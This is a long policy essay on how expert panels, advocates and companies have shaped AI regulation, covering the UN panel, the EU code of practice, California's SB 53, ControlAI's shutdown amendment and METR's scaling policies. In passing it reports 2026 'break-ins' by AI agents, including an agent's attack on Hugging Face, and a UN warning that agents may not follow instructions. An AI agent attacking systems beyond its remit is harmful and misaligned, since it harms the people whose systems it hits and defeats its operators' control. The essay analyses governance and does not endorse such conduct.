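The UN panel has a wider subject. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the panel to publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Secretary-General António Guterres selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. They include two Americans and two Chinese, and their specialities range from robotics to children's rights. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

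Governments had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on its membership. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that member states approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, saying that Russia's expert had a conflict of interest because he managed a leading state-owned bank.

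The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The report also covered jobs, health, minority languages and the environment. A few days later, the members presented their findings to governments in Geneva. The first full report is due in 2027.

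It is too early to say whether any government has changed a policy because of the UN's AI scientific panel. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the panel will report on its progress up to twice a year to hear views. This gives governments a chance to influence the panel, but they don't have to reply to it or act on its findings. The panel may matter most in countries that have no testing institute of their own and would otherwise rely on what AI companies tell them.

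The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report aren't fully independent, so their agreement on a conclusion doesn't amount to two separate confirmations of it. Bengio leads both, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report.

### Europe's code of practice

The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice had much more influence over a text that companies would use. The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models, but it describes these duties only in broad terms. The Act therefore provided for a code to explain how a company could comply.

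In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write a code of practice for them. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the consultation. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July, three weeks before the EU's legal duties for these models took effect.

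The list of risks that every company must assess changed between drafts. Early versions included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made assessing it optional and left four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Civil rights groups and several members of the European Parliament protested. Under the final code, those four stayed compulsory, but companies also had to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which restored part of what the protesters had lost.

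Outside testing was another point of dispute. The code requires independent evaluators to examine the most capable models, but a company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Google and Meta had both attacked the drafts in early 2025, and Google objected particularly to outside testing. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model makers had private workshops with the chairs while other participants had much less chance to speak.

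The order of events fits the campaigners' view that companies weakened the code, but doesn't prove that they did. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and the chairs may have concluded that discrimination by AI did not qualify because simpler systems also cause it. The chairs also needed companies to sign the code, because it was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

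The chairs still had influence that few AI advisers have had. They made loss of control a risk that the main American companies promised the EU they would assess, and a company that ignores the code has to show regulators that it meets the law in some other way. The chairs had this influence because the Act had already created the duties and set a deadline. Bengio's scientific reports draw on much of the same knowledge but are not written to implement a law.

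The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission chooses its members, who must have no ties to AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission may then demand information from the company, test the model and require changes.

An alert can also draw attention to a model that the Act's automatic test has missed. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. If the panel notices a dangerous model below that threshold, it can ask the Commission to bring it under the stricter rules. The weak point is that the Act says the Commission "may" act on an alert, which leaves it free to do nothing.

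### The Homeland Security board

Biden's 2023 order told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. The department launched it in April 2024 to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Quartz listed 22 founding members, 13 of whom ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, an airline and an oil producer. The other nine were public officials, civil rights leaders, two researchers and the head of a non-profit that reviews AI models. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, chaired the board.

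Members of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board could speak directly to a cabinet secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas. But he had little power over AI companies, and no pending rule depended on the board's advice. Few members had made their names in AI safety research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest, and he ran one of the companies that stricter rules would affect.

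In November 2024 the department published a framework that it had developed with the board. It suggested voluntary steps that cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and governments could each take to keep critical systems safe. Trump had won the presidential election nine days earlier, and in January 2025 his administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

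The framework may have helped some operators decide what to ask of their suppliers. But the companies on the board were unlikely to approve duties they didn't want, and a new administration could end the board without asking Congress, however prominent its members were.

### California before and after its working group

California comes closest to a natural comparison. State Senator Scott Wiener sent Governor Gavin Newsom two bills on advanced AI a year apart, and Newsom appointed a group of experts in between.

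The first bill, SB 1047, passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the technology, supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would damage American AI research. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that Jason Kwon of OpenAI predicted the bill would drive engineers out of the state.

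Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on empirical analysis. He then asked Fei-Fei Li to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

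In the meantime, Wiener had introduced his second bill, SB 53, initially a modest proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre called CalCompute. Tech Policy Press reports that he was "closely monitoring" the working group, and that after its final report he changed the bill to match the report more closely. The new version required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

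In July an Assembly committee went further and amended the bill to require audits from 2030, saying this would follow the group's advice on third-party assessment. By early September the bill no longer required the audits. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among about a dozen changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

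| | SB 1047 | Working group's advice | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Add safeguards and hold back models with unreasonable risks | Disclose risks and safeguards | Publish safety plans and a report on each model | Publish safety plans and a report on each model |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Third-party assessment | Compulsory audits from 2030 | Companies disclose whether they use outside evaluators |
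| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, including for stolen models | Within 15 days, mostly for incidents that hurt people |
| Company size | No revenue test | Avoid general tests of company size | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Keeping the scope current | A new state board | Allow both thresholds and measures to change | The attorney general makes rules | A state department advises the legislature |

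The maximum fine also fell, from $10 million in the earlier version to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train a model that caused serious harm, so a developer that spent $200 million on computation could have owed $20 million for a first offence.

Before September, the bill required a company to report losing control of a model if this caused death, injury or property damage. The final text counts property damage only if it is part of a catastrophe costing over $1 billion. This cut matters more after the AI agent break-ins of 2026. OpenAI could plausibly argue that its agent's attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's definition, though the earlier wording would have covered it more clearly.

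### How much did the working group change?

The best evidence for the working group's influence is how Wiener's bill changed between February and July. If he would otherwise have limited the bill to whistleblower protections and CalCompute, California has its rules on safety plans and incidents because of the group's report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also concluded that the final law adopted key elements of the report.

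But February's bill is a poor guide to what Wiener wanted. He had sponsored SB 1047, which already contained safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. He may have introduced a short bill only as a placeholder while he waited to hear from the governor's experts. In that case, the experts mainly showed him what Newsom might sign and taught him little about policy.

Newsom probably signed SB 53 more because it was weaker than SB 1047 than because of the working group's evidence. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applies its main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so his complaint applies to it at least as strongly. The group can't have persuaded him to drop this objection, because it also warned against relying on company size. It seems more likely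 that he cared about the burden on companies, and SB 53 had removed most of it.

The industry had also changed its position. In 2024 Anthropic had said only that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it formally supported SB 53, explaining that the bill would turn practices it and its competitors already followed into legal duties. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such safety plans in 2025. A bill that requires companies to continue existing practices is much easier to sign than one that could block a release.

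Newsom also had a national political reason to sign a state law, because it let him present California as a responsible alternative to Trump. When he released the group's report in June, his office contrasted it with a federal bill that it said would gut protections against harmful AI (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

A state can pass such a bill without an expert group like California's, as New York's legislature did with the RAISE Act in June 2025. That bill was stricter than SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. However, New York's governor agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including lower fines. The California group may therefore have influenced New York's law through SB 53, although a governor under pressure from the same companies might have asked for similar cuts anyway.

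Both sides of the Californian debate cited the working group. Anthropic said the bill put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations used the group's report to argue against the revenue threshold and against disclosing too much about security. The report gave both sides a common standard, which probably made a compromise easier. But the group couldn't make legislators keep the provisions that companies disliked, and the audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months.

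### Do panels just lend authority to decisions already taken?

A sceptic could say that Newsom had decided on light regulation when he vetoed SB 1047, and then found experts to recommend it. Li had publicly opposed the bill and had recently co-founded an AI company, World Labs. With her as one of its leaders, the group was unlikely to propose reviving the bill.

One reply is that the group asked for more than the governor or the companies wanted, which a panel that existed only to approve a decision would have had no reason to do. It supported third-party assessment and wider whistleblower protection, and the legislature later had to remove the audits and the protection for contractors before the bill became law.

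A panel can also limit the leader who appoints it. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as carrying out the advice of experts Newsom had convened. Newsom could still have vetoed the bill, but he had said he wanted policy to follow the evidence, so he would have had to explain why he was rejecting his own group's advice. Haas thought experts might gain influence this way even when a leader first consults them for political cover.

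These replies rebut the charge that the group changed nothing, but the sceptic is still partly right. Newsom set the range of likely answers when he appointed the group, and the group then influenced which of them became law. The sceptic's case is weaker in Europe, where legislators had decided that there would be a code before anyone named the chairs, but hadn't decided what it would contain.

The sceptic's account fits the Homeland Security board best. The government wanted companies to cooperate voluntarily and invited their leaders to advise it, and the board produced a plan for voluntary cooperation. The members may have reached that view on the merits, but the result would have been the same if they hadn't.

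### Does seeking consensus remove the content that matters?

A panel that needs broad agreement may keep what everyone already accepts and drop anything a government could act on. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" that doesn't commit any member to every point. In a statement issued with the report (United Nations, 2026), Ressa said the risks to societies, security and "to our species" were too high. The report's summary is more cautious, warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but giving as much attention to unequal access to AI.

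This difference in tone may reflect what 40 people could agree on, or the difference between a scientific summary and a quotation for journalists. Nobody outside the panel can tell which without seeing its drafts. The report leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI for a reason unrelated to consensus: the General Assembly excluded them from the panel's work.

Defenders of consensus can point out that agreement makes a finding harder to dismiss. If Bengio alone warned that companies can't guarantee control of their agents, a minister could attribute the warning to his well-known views. That is harder when the warning comes from a panel that includes experts from China, Russia, India and the United States. The finding is also strong enough to support a policy, such as requiring companies to test agents before release, even though the panel doesn't propose one.

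Politicians can also add the recommendation themselves. At the launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Leaving the recommendation to politicians protects the scientists from the charge that they are campaigning, but it also lets governments welcome the science and ignore the Secretary-General.

The panel doesn't follow the ban on recommendations very strictly. It writes that discussions between governments, scientists and AI developers need a more permanent forum, and calls a UN platform "one promising option". That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which created the panel. Members evidently found it easier to agree on a new forum than on questions such as when a government should stop a company from releasing a model.

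A panel can avoid some of this loss by reporting its members' disagreements. Each member might publish how likely they think a serious loss of control is, or what evidence would change their mind. The UN panel's mandate already allows it to describe disagreements among scientists. When governments appointed the panel's members, the British delegate urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. Readers could then tell whether the panel had left out a risk because its members thought it unlikely or because they couldn't agree about it.

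## Influence without a state role

Most people who try to change AI policy have neither a government post nor a seat on an official panel. They include campaigners, academics and independent evaluators. AI companies are outsiders too, though they know more about their own models than any government does and stand to gain or lose money from the rules.

Outsiders have six main routes to influence. They can hand a legislator a finished bill or amendment. They can supply evidence that officials can't produce, for example by testing a model that no government has the staff to test. They can raise public attention until ministers feel they have to respond, or brief legislators one at a time. They can set a private standard, such as a safety plan that companies adopt voluntarily, and hope legislators later copy it into law. They can also work through another government, whose rules or diplomats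 may then put pressure on their own government.

### Nuclear arms control

In the 1950s diplomats mostly discussed disarmament, or getting rid of weapons. A group of American strategists and scientists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT, thought that two enemies could keep their weapons and still cooperate to make war less likely. In *The emergence of cooperation*, an article in Haas's special issue, Adler (1992) credits this epistemic community with a key role in creating the idea of arms control that other countries came to share.

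The group's most surprising conclusion was that missile defences could be dangerous. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. The victim can still fire 200, which is enough to deter almost anyone. But if the attacker's defences can stop 190 of these, only ten will get through, and the attacker's leaders might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other country would foresee this and build more missiles. Both would be safer if they agreed to limit their defences.

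By the end of 1960, the group had worked out most of this, held a summer study, and filled an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In January 1961 John F. Kennedy became president and brought several members into government, including Jerome Wiesner of MIT as his science adviser. Congress created an arms control agency that September.

Members of the group also argued with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957 in a Canadian village of that name. At the 1964 conference two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, made the case against missile defences, and the Soviet participants mostly rejected it. The discussion continued in smaller meetings. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still dismissed the argument when the US defence secretary put it to him in 1967. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each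 to two defended sites.

It is uncertain how much the meetings contributed to this. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, draws on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista and concludes that the meetings probably changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The evidence that those scientists then changed their government's position is weaker. Rani thinks it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits anyway, for other reasons, and doubts that Pugwash was necessary for the treaty. Pugwash is also famous partly because it seems to have worked, so it is a best case for unofficial diplomacy rather than a typical one.

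Before any of them joined the Kennedy administration, the Americans had produced the theory and most of the proposals, and had started talking to the Soviets. Changing policy on missile defence took another decade. Even in 1960 they weren't complete outsiders, since the Air Force paid for much of RAND's work and Wiesner had already advised President Eisenhower. But outsiders were important again in 1968, when the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe publicly attacked the planned American missile defences. The following year the Senate split evenly over the plan, and the vice president cast the deciding vote.

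The case also complicates Haas's claim about shocks. Adler points out that nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two armed powers, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. The experts were influential partly because there had been no such war to test their theories against.

### Open letters

*Activism by the AI Community* describes a 2015 open letter about weapons that select and kill targets without human involvement. By 2020, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. The letter was part of a wider campaign for a ban that began in 2013, the year governments agreed to discuss such weapons at UN talks. Researchers helped put the subject on the agenda and keep it there, but they did not get a ban.

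The two best-known letters about advanced AI appeared in the spring of 2023. In the first, in March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and no leading laboratory stopped. But a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act said they shared the signatories' central worry and called for an international summit.

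In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made no specific demand, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a major speech that September, and Rishi Sunak quoted it in October.

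The statement therefore reached the level of attention, and it may have made Sunak's summit easier to justify. But Sunak had discussed existential threats with the three company heads several days before it came out, so it can't have introduced him to the idea. Its most lasting use has been by other campaigners, who can cite it to show a sceptical politician that the warning comes from Nobel laureates and the industry itself.

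### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. It offered each a briefing and then asked them to sign a short declaration. The declaration opens by referring to the 2023 statement's warning about extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

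By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did most of the work. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. That is a high rate, although people who accept an invitation to discuss extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore it.

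These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares the campaign with eight others. The comparison isn't independent, because members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded wrote it, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The figures still help show what signatures are worth.

| Campaign | Aim | Support | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
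| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | No law |
| Zero Hour | A law on climate and nature | 246 parliamentarians | About 5½ years | No law |
| The Big Ask | A law requiring cuts in carbon emissions | 412 MPs signed a motion | 3½ years | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | Referendum in 2016 |

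ControlAI gained roughly 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, the most similar campaign. The table suggests, however, that the number of supporters is a poor guide to success. The People's Pledge had the fewest supporters and still got its referendum, probably because 81 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Europe and the party's leaders feared losing more votes. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which protects the campaign from changes of government but doesn't threaten any party leader with a rebellion.

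The campaign has also asked for more over time. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (ControlAI, 2026) describes how the group first built awareness and then argued for a prohibition. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham for a ban on superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). If the signatories were mostly earlier supporters of the campaign, about three-quarters of its Westminster supporters accepted the stronger demand.

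Supporters of ControlAI's campaign don't all want the same things. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A government could make that investment without granting ControlAI's main request.

### The texts ControlAI wrote

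ControlAI has worked on legislation as well as giving briefings. Its *Campaign Statement* says parliamentary lawyers helped it prepare a full draft bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office. In March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, it also helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, write an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened many lives, critical infrastructure or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs backed the amendment. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a similar power in the Lords.

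In September Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to pressure the government. The government opposed the bill and rejected the shutdown power. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access at home would not stop people from building or misusing systems elsewhere.

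ControlAI has therefore had plenty of access and attention in Parliament, but its proposals have not been adopted. Its campaign may have helped prompt the government's own plan to cover "loss-of-control" risks in the same bill, since Sobel's amendment had raised them months earlier. But the AI Security Institute and the summer's break-ins are at least as likely to have prompted it.

The campaign's main problem seems to be that it mostly reached backbenchers, not ministers. Ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and even a fully persuaded backbencher can do little more than ask them to listen. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. lgonza admits that the comparison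 is uneven, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, and that ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act shows outsiders getting further when they already have a detailed proposal. New York Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in 2025. It borrowed heavily from the Californian bill that Newsom had vetoed, which advocacy groups including the Center for AI Safety's political arm had sponsored. Encode, an AI policy group that began as a youth organisation, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, pressed legislators to pass the New York bill and then Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

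Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to her changes. The final law dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for repeat offences to $3 million. But it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

The advocates got a law adopted, though it was weaker than they wanted. It is too early to tell whether the law will last, because it takes effect in January 2027. The advocates' influence is also hard to separate from that of Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, had worked in the technology industry, and could write and defend much of the bill himself. The advocates may have mattered most after the legislature passed the bill, when the governor was deciding what to keep and the companies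 were pressing her to weaken it.

### METR and private standards

Outsiders have most clearly shaped AI law through a private standard, the responsible scaling policy. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, developed and promoted the idea in 2023. It began as the team at Paul Christiano's organisation that tested GPT-4. In a responsible scaling policy, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it must have if a model has them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it had protections that testers could not easily defeat.

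Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. The European Union then asked companies for a similar document in its code of practice, and California and New York required one by law about two years after a small non-profit came up with the idea.

Private plans gave legislators a tested model that companies had already accepted, and several governments adopted it at once. Without those plans, governments would probably have chosen a different model. They might have licensed each release, as they do with medicines, or set a few fixed technical limits.

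The disadvantage is that laws of this kind mostly require a company to publish a plan and follow it, while the company decides much of what the plan contains. METR supplied the structure, but the companies chose commitments they found acceptable. Legislators who copy an industry's existing practice are also unlikely to require anything the industry has refused to do.

METR supplies evidence too. In March 2025 it reported that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Officials had no comparable measure, and the International AI Safety Report used METR's work. The evidence has probably affected how officials think about the speed of progress, but it's hard to name a rule that exists because of it. METR needs AI companies' permission to examine their unreleased models, so the companies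 affect which evidence reaches governments.

### Companies as outsiders

AI companies use all six routes and have advantages on most of them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through research funding, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts feared that this would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured the wrong goals. The interviews record what experts suspect, but they don't show how often companies succeed.

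Documents provide firmer evidence in a few cases. In 2023 *Time* obtained a paper in which OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The final AI Act did not treat them that way. But Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and legislators created separate duties for general-purpose models, so the document can't show that OpenAI's request caused this outcome.

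Companies also spend far more than most advocates. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By early 2026, Meta had reportedly set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

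Leading the Future named Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Even if spending against a candidate changes few votes, legislators who see a colleague attacked for sponsoring an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one. It is almost impossible to measure how many bills are never introduced for this reason.

The money doesn't seem to have made voters less willing to regulate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Wiblin thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against the government, and people tend to call a subject important when a pollster raises it. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed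 development. Advocates now have public support but will need to turn it into specific votes in Congress.

The industry is also divided. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of rules that other companies oppose, and has told legislators that it already follows some of the practices they want to require. Its support may be sincere, but the rules would also burden competitors that don't follow those practices. Legislators can accept Anthropic's evidence about what is technically feasible without deciding which motive is stronger, but they should be more careful about its advice on which companies a rule should cover.

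### Pressure from employees and the September pledges

Employees have another kind of leverage over companies, since they can refuse to work for one whose conduct they dislike. *Activism by the AI Community* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that individual researchers "have a lot of power" because there are too few of them. In 2018, 50 researchers boycotted a South Korean university over its work with an arms manufacturer, and the university soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

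In July 2026 AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate the speed of development, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about pacing the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

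The repeated phrase suggests that the chief executives had noticed the employees' letter. It is weak evidence that the letter caused the pledges, because the summer's break-ins had given both companies an urgent reason to look trustworthy. The evidence doesn't support a level of influence higher than attention for the letter.

The pledges quickly moved into official practice. By the end of September the White House Accord included outside auditors, and in October an Australian parliamentary committee asked for independent experts inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

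The accord adopted only part of what safety researchers wanted, because an auditor hired by a company is weaker than an evaluator who has a permanent place inside it and is free to publish their findings. The companies may also have made tougher rules less likely by volunteering first. The pledges will have been a first step if Congress passes one of the bills, but a substitute for legislation if it decides that voluntary auditing is enough.

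### Working through another government

The Cabinet Office rejected a shutdown power on the grounds that AI built abroad would remain dangerous. The same reasoning supports seeking influence in more than one country. Sobel's supporters asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to promote an international agreement. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, had urged Britain to lead a pause, citing warnings from the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report as well as the campaigners. Official evidence can thus help an outsider's case even when the officials who produced it haven't endorsed the remedy.

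ControlAI has started similar work elsewhere. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. The report also credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Several people from the AI safety community testified at those hearings. Hearings show legislators' interest rather than a change in policy, and the evidence that ControlAI helped bring these about comes mainly from ControlAI itself.

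Bills to ban superintelligence appeared in both Britain and the United States in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links them to growing fears about systems escaping human control. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause development of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU uses the same threshold to identify its riskiest general-purpose models, and the American sponsors may have copied it or chosen the same round number independently. The House and Senate versions of the American bill went to committee, while the British bill was due for its second reading on 13 November without the government's support.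 So far this route has produced proposals and hearings on superintelligence but no law.

Companies can also influence policy through other governments. In 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt its code of practice for AI models, after several American companies had criticized the code. The Commission went ahead with it, but the text had become easier for companies to accept.

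### Do outsiders need an insider?

One objection to crediting outsiders is that they succeed only when someone in government takes up their cause. Wiesner took the arms control theorists' ideas into the White House, and Bores took the advocates' text into the New York legislature. ControlAI had no minister backing it and did not get a law passed.

Only legislators can pass a bill, so outsiders who want one passed need their support. It is less clear whether outsiders persuade insiders or find people who already agree with them. ControlAI's record is some evidence of persuasion. Almost half of the politicians it briefed signed a statement on a subject that few of them had previously discussed in public, and it says it started without any parliamentary contacts. Some of the politicians may have already agreed and only needed to be asked. ControlAI could test this by choosing at random which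 politicians to approach first, then comparing what the two groups said about AI in Parliament before it approached the second.

Private standards are the best counterexample to the objection that outside experts need an ally in government. METR's idea spread among companies before any legislator required it, which gave officials something to copy. METR did need people inside the companies who wanted such a policy and had the power to adopt it. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worried about AI safety for years. Outsiders therefore still need an ally who can act, but that ally may work for a company.

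An outsider's influence also depends on the power or access of the insider they find. Sobel could introduce a bill but could not get time and votes for it. Bores belonged to the majority party in a legislature that could pass his bill without the support of the governor's staff, and Kennedy's advisers could speak to the president directly. This fits Löblová's finding that experts fail when nobody with the power to decide listens to them, even if many others do.

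### Research or political will?

By 2026, people working on AI governance disagreed about what the field lacked most. Some thought it had enough policy ideas but too little political will. Companies had yet to adopt many of the precautions researchers already knew about, and politicians had heard little about the worst risks. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, only about 7% raised concerns about loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or anything comparable. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the field had about 203 full-time researchers in the United States and 56 advocates. On this view, more people should meet officials, and do so repeatedly, because one conversation rarely changes anyone's priorities.

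Others worry about acting before the rules are good enough. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously but thinks hasty governments could lock in bad regulation. Researchers who become advocates can also lose the trust that gets them into technical discussions. How much these drawbacks matter depends on how likely and how close one thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover near one half will accept a clumsy law that someone who puts it at one in a thousand would reject.

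Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, combines the two approaches. She suggests that advocates build political interest, support measures that also serve governments' other aims, and prepare detailed proposals for when interest returns. The last suggestion follows Kingdon's account of policy windows, and events in the summer of 2026 tested it. Outside auditing was ready and required little of governments, and it went into the White House Accord within weeks. ControlAI's proposed shutdown power was also ready, but British ministers rejected it. Preparing a proposal seems to help mainly when the government can accept what it would require.

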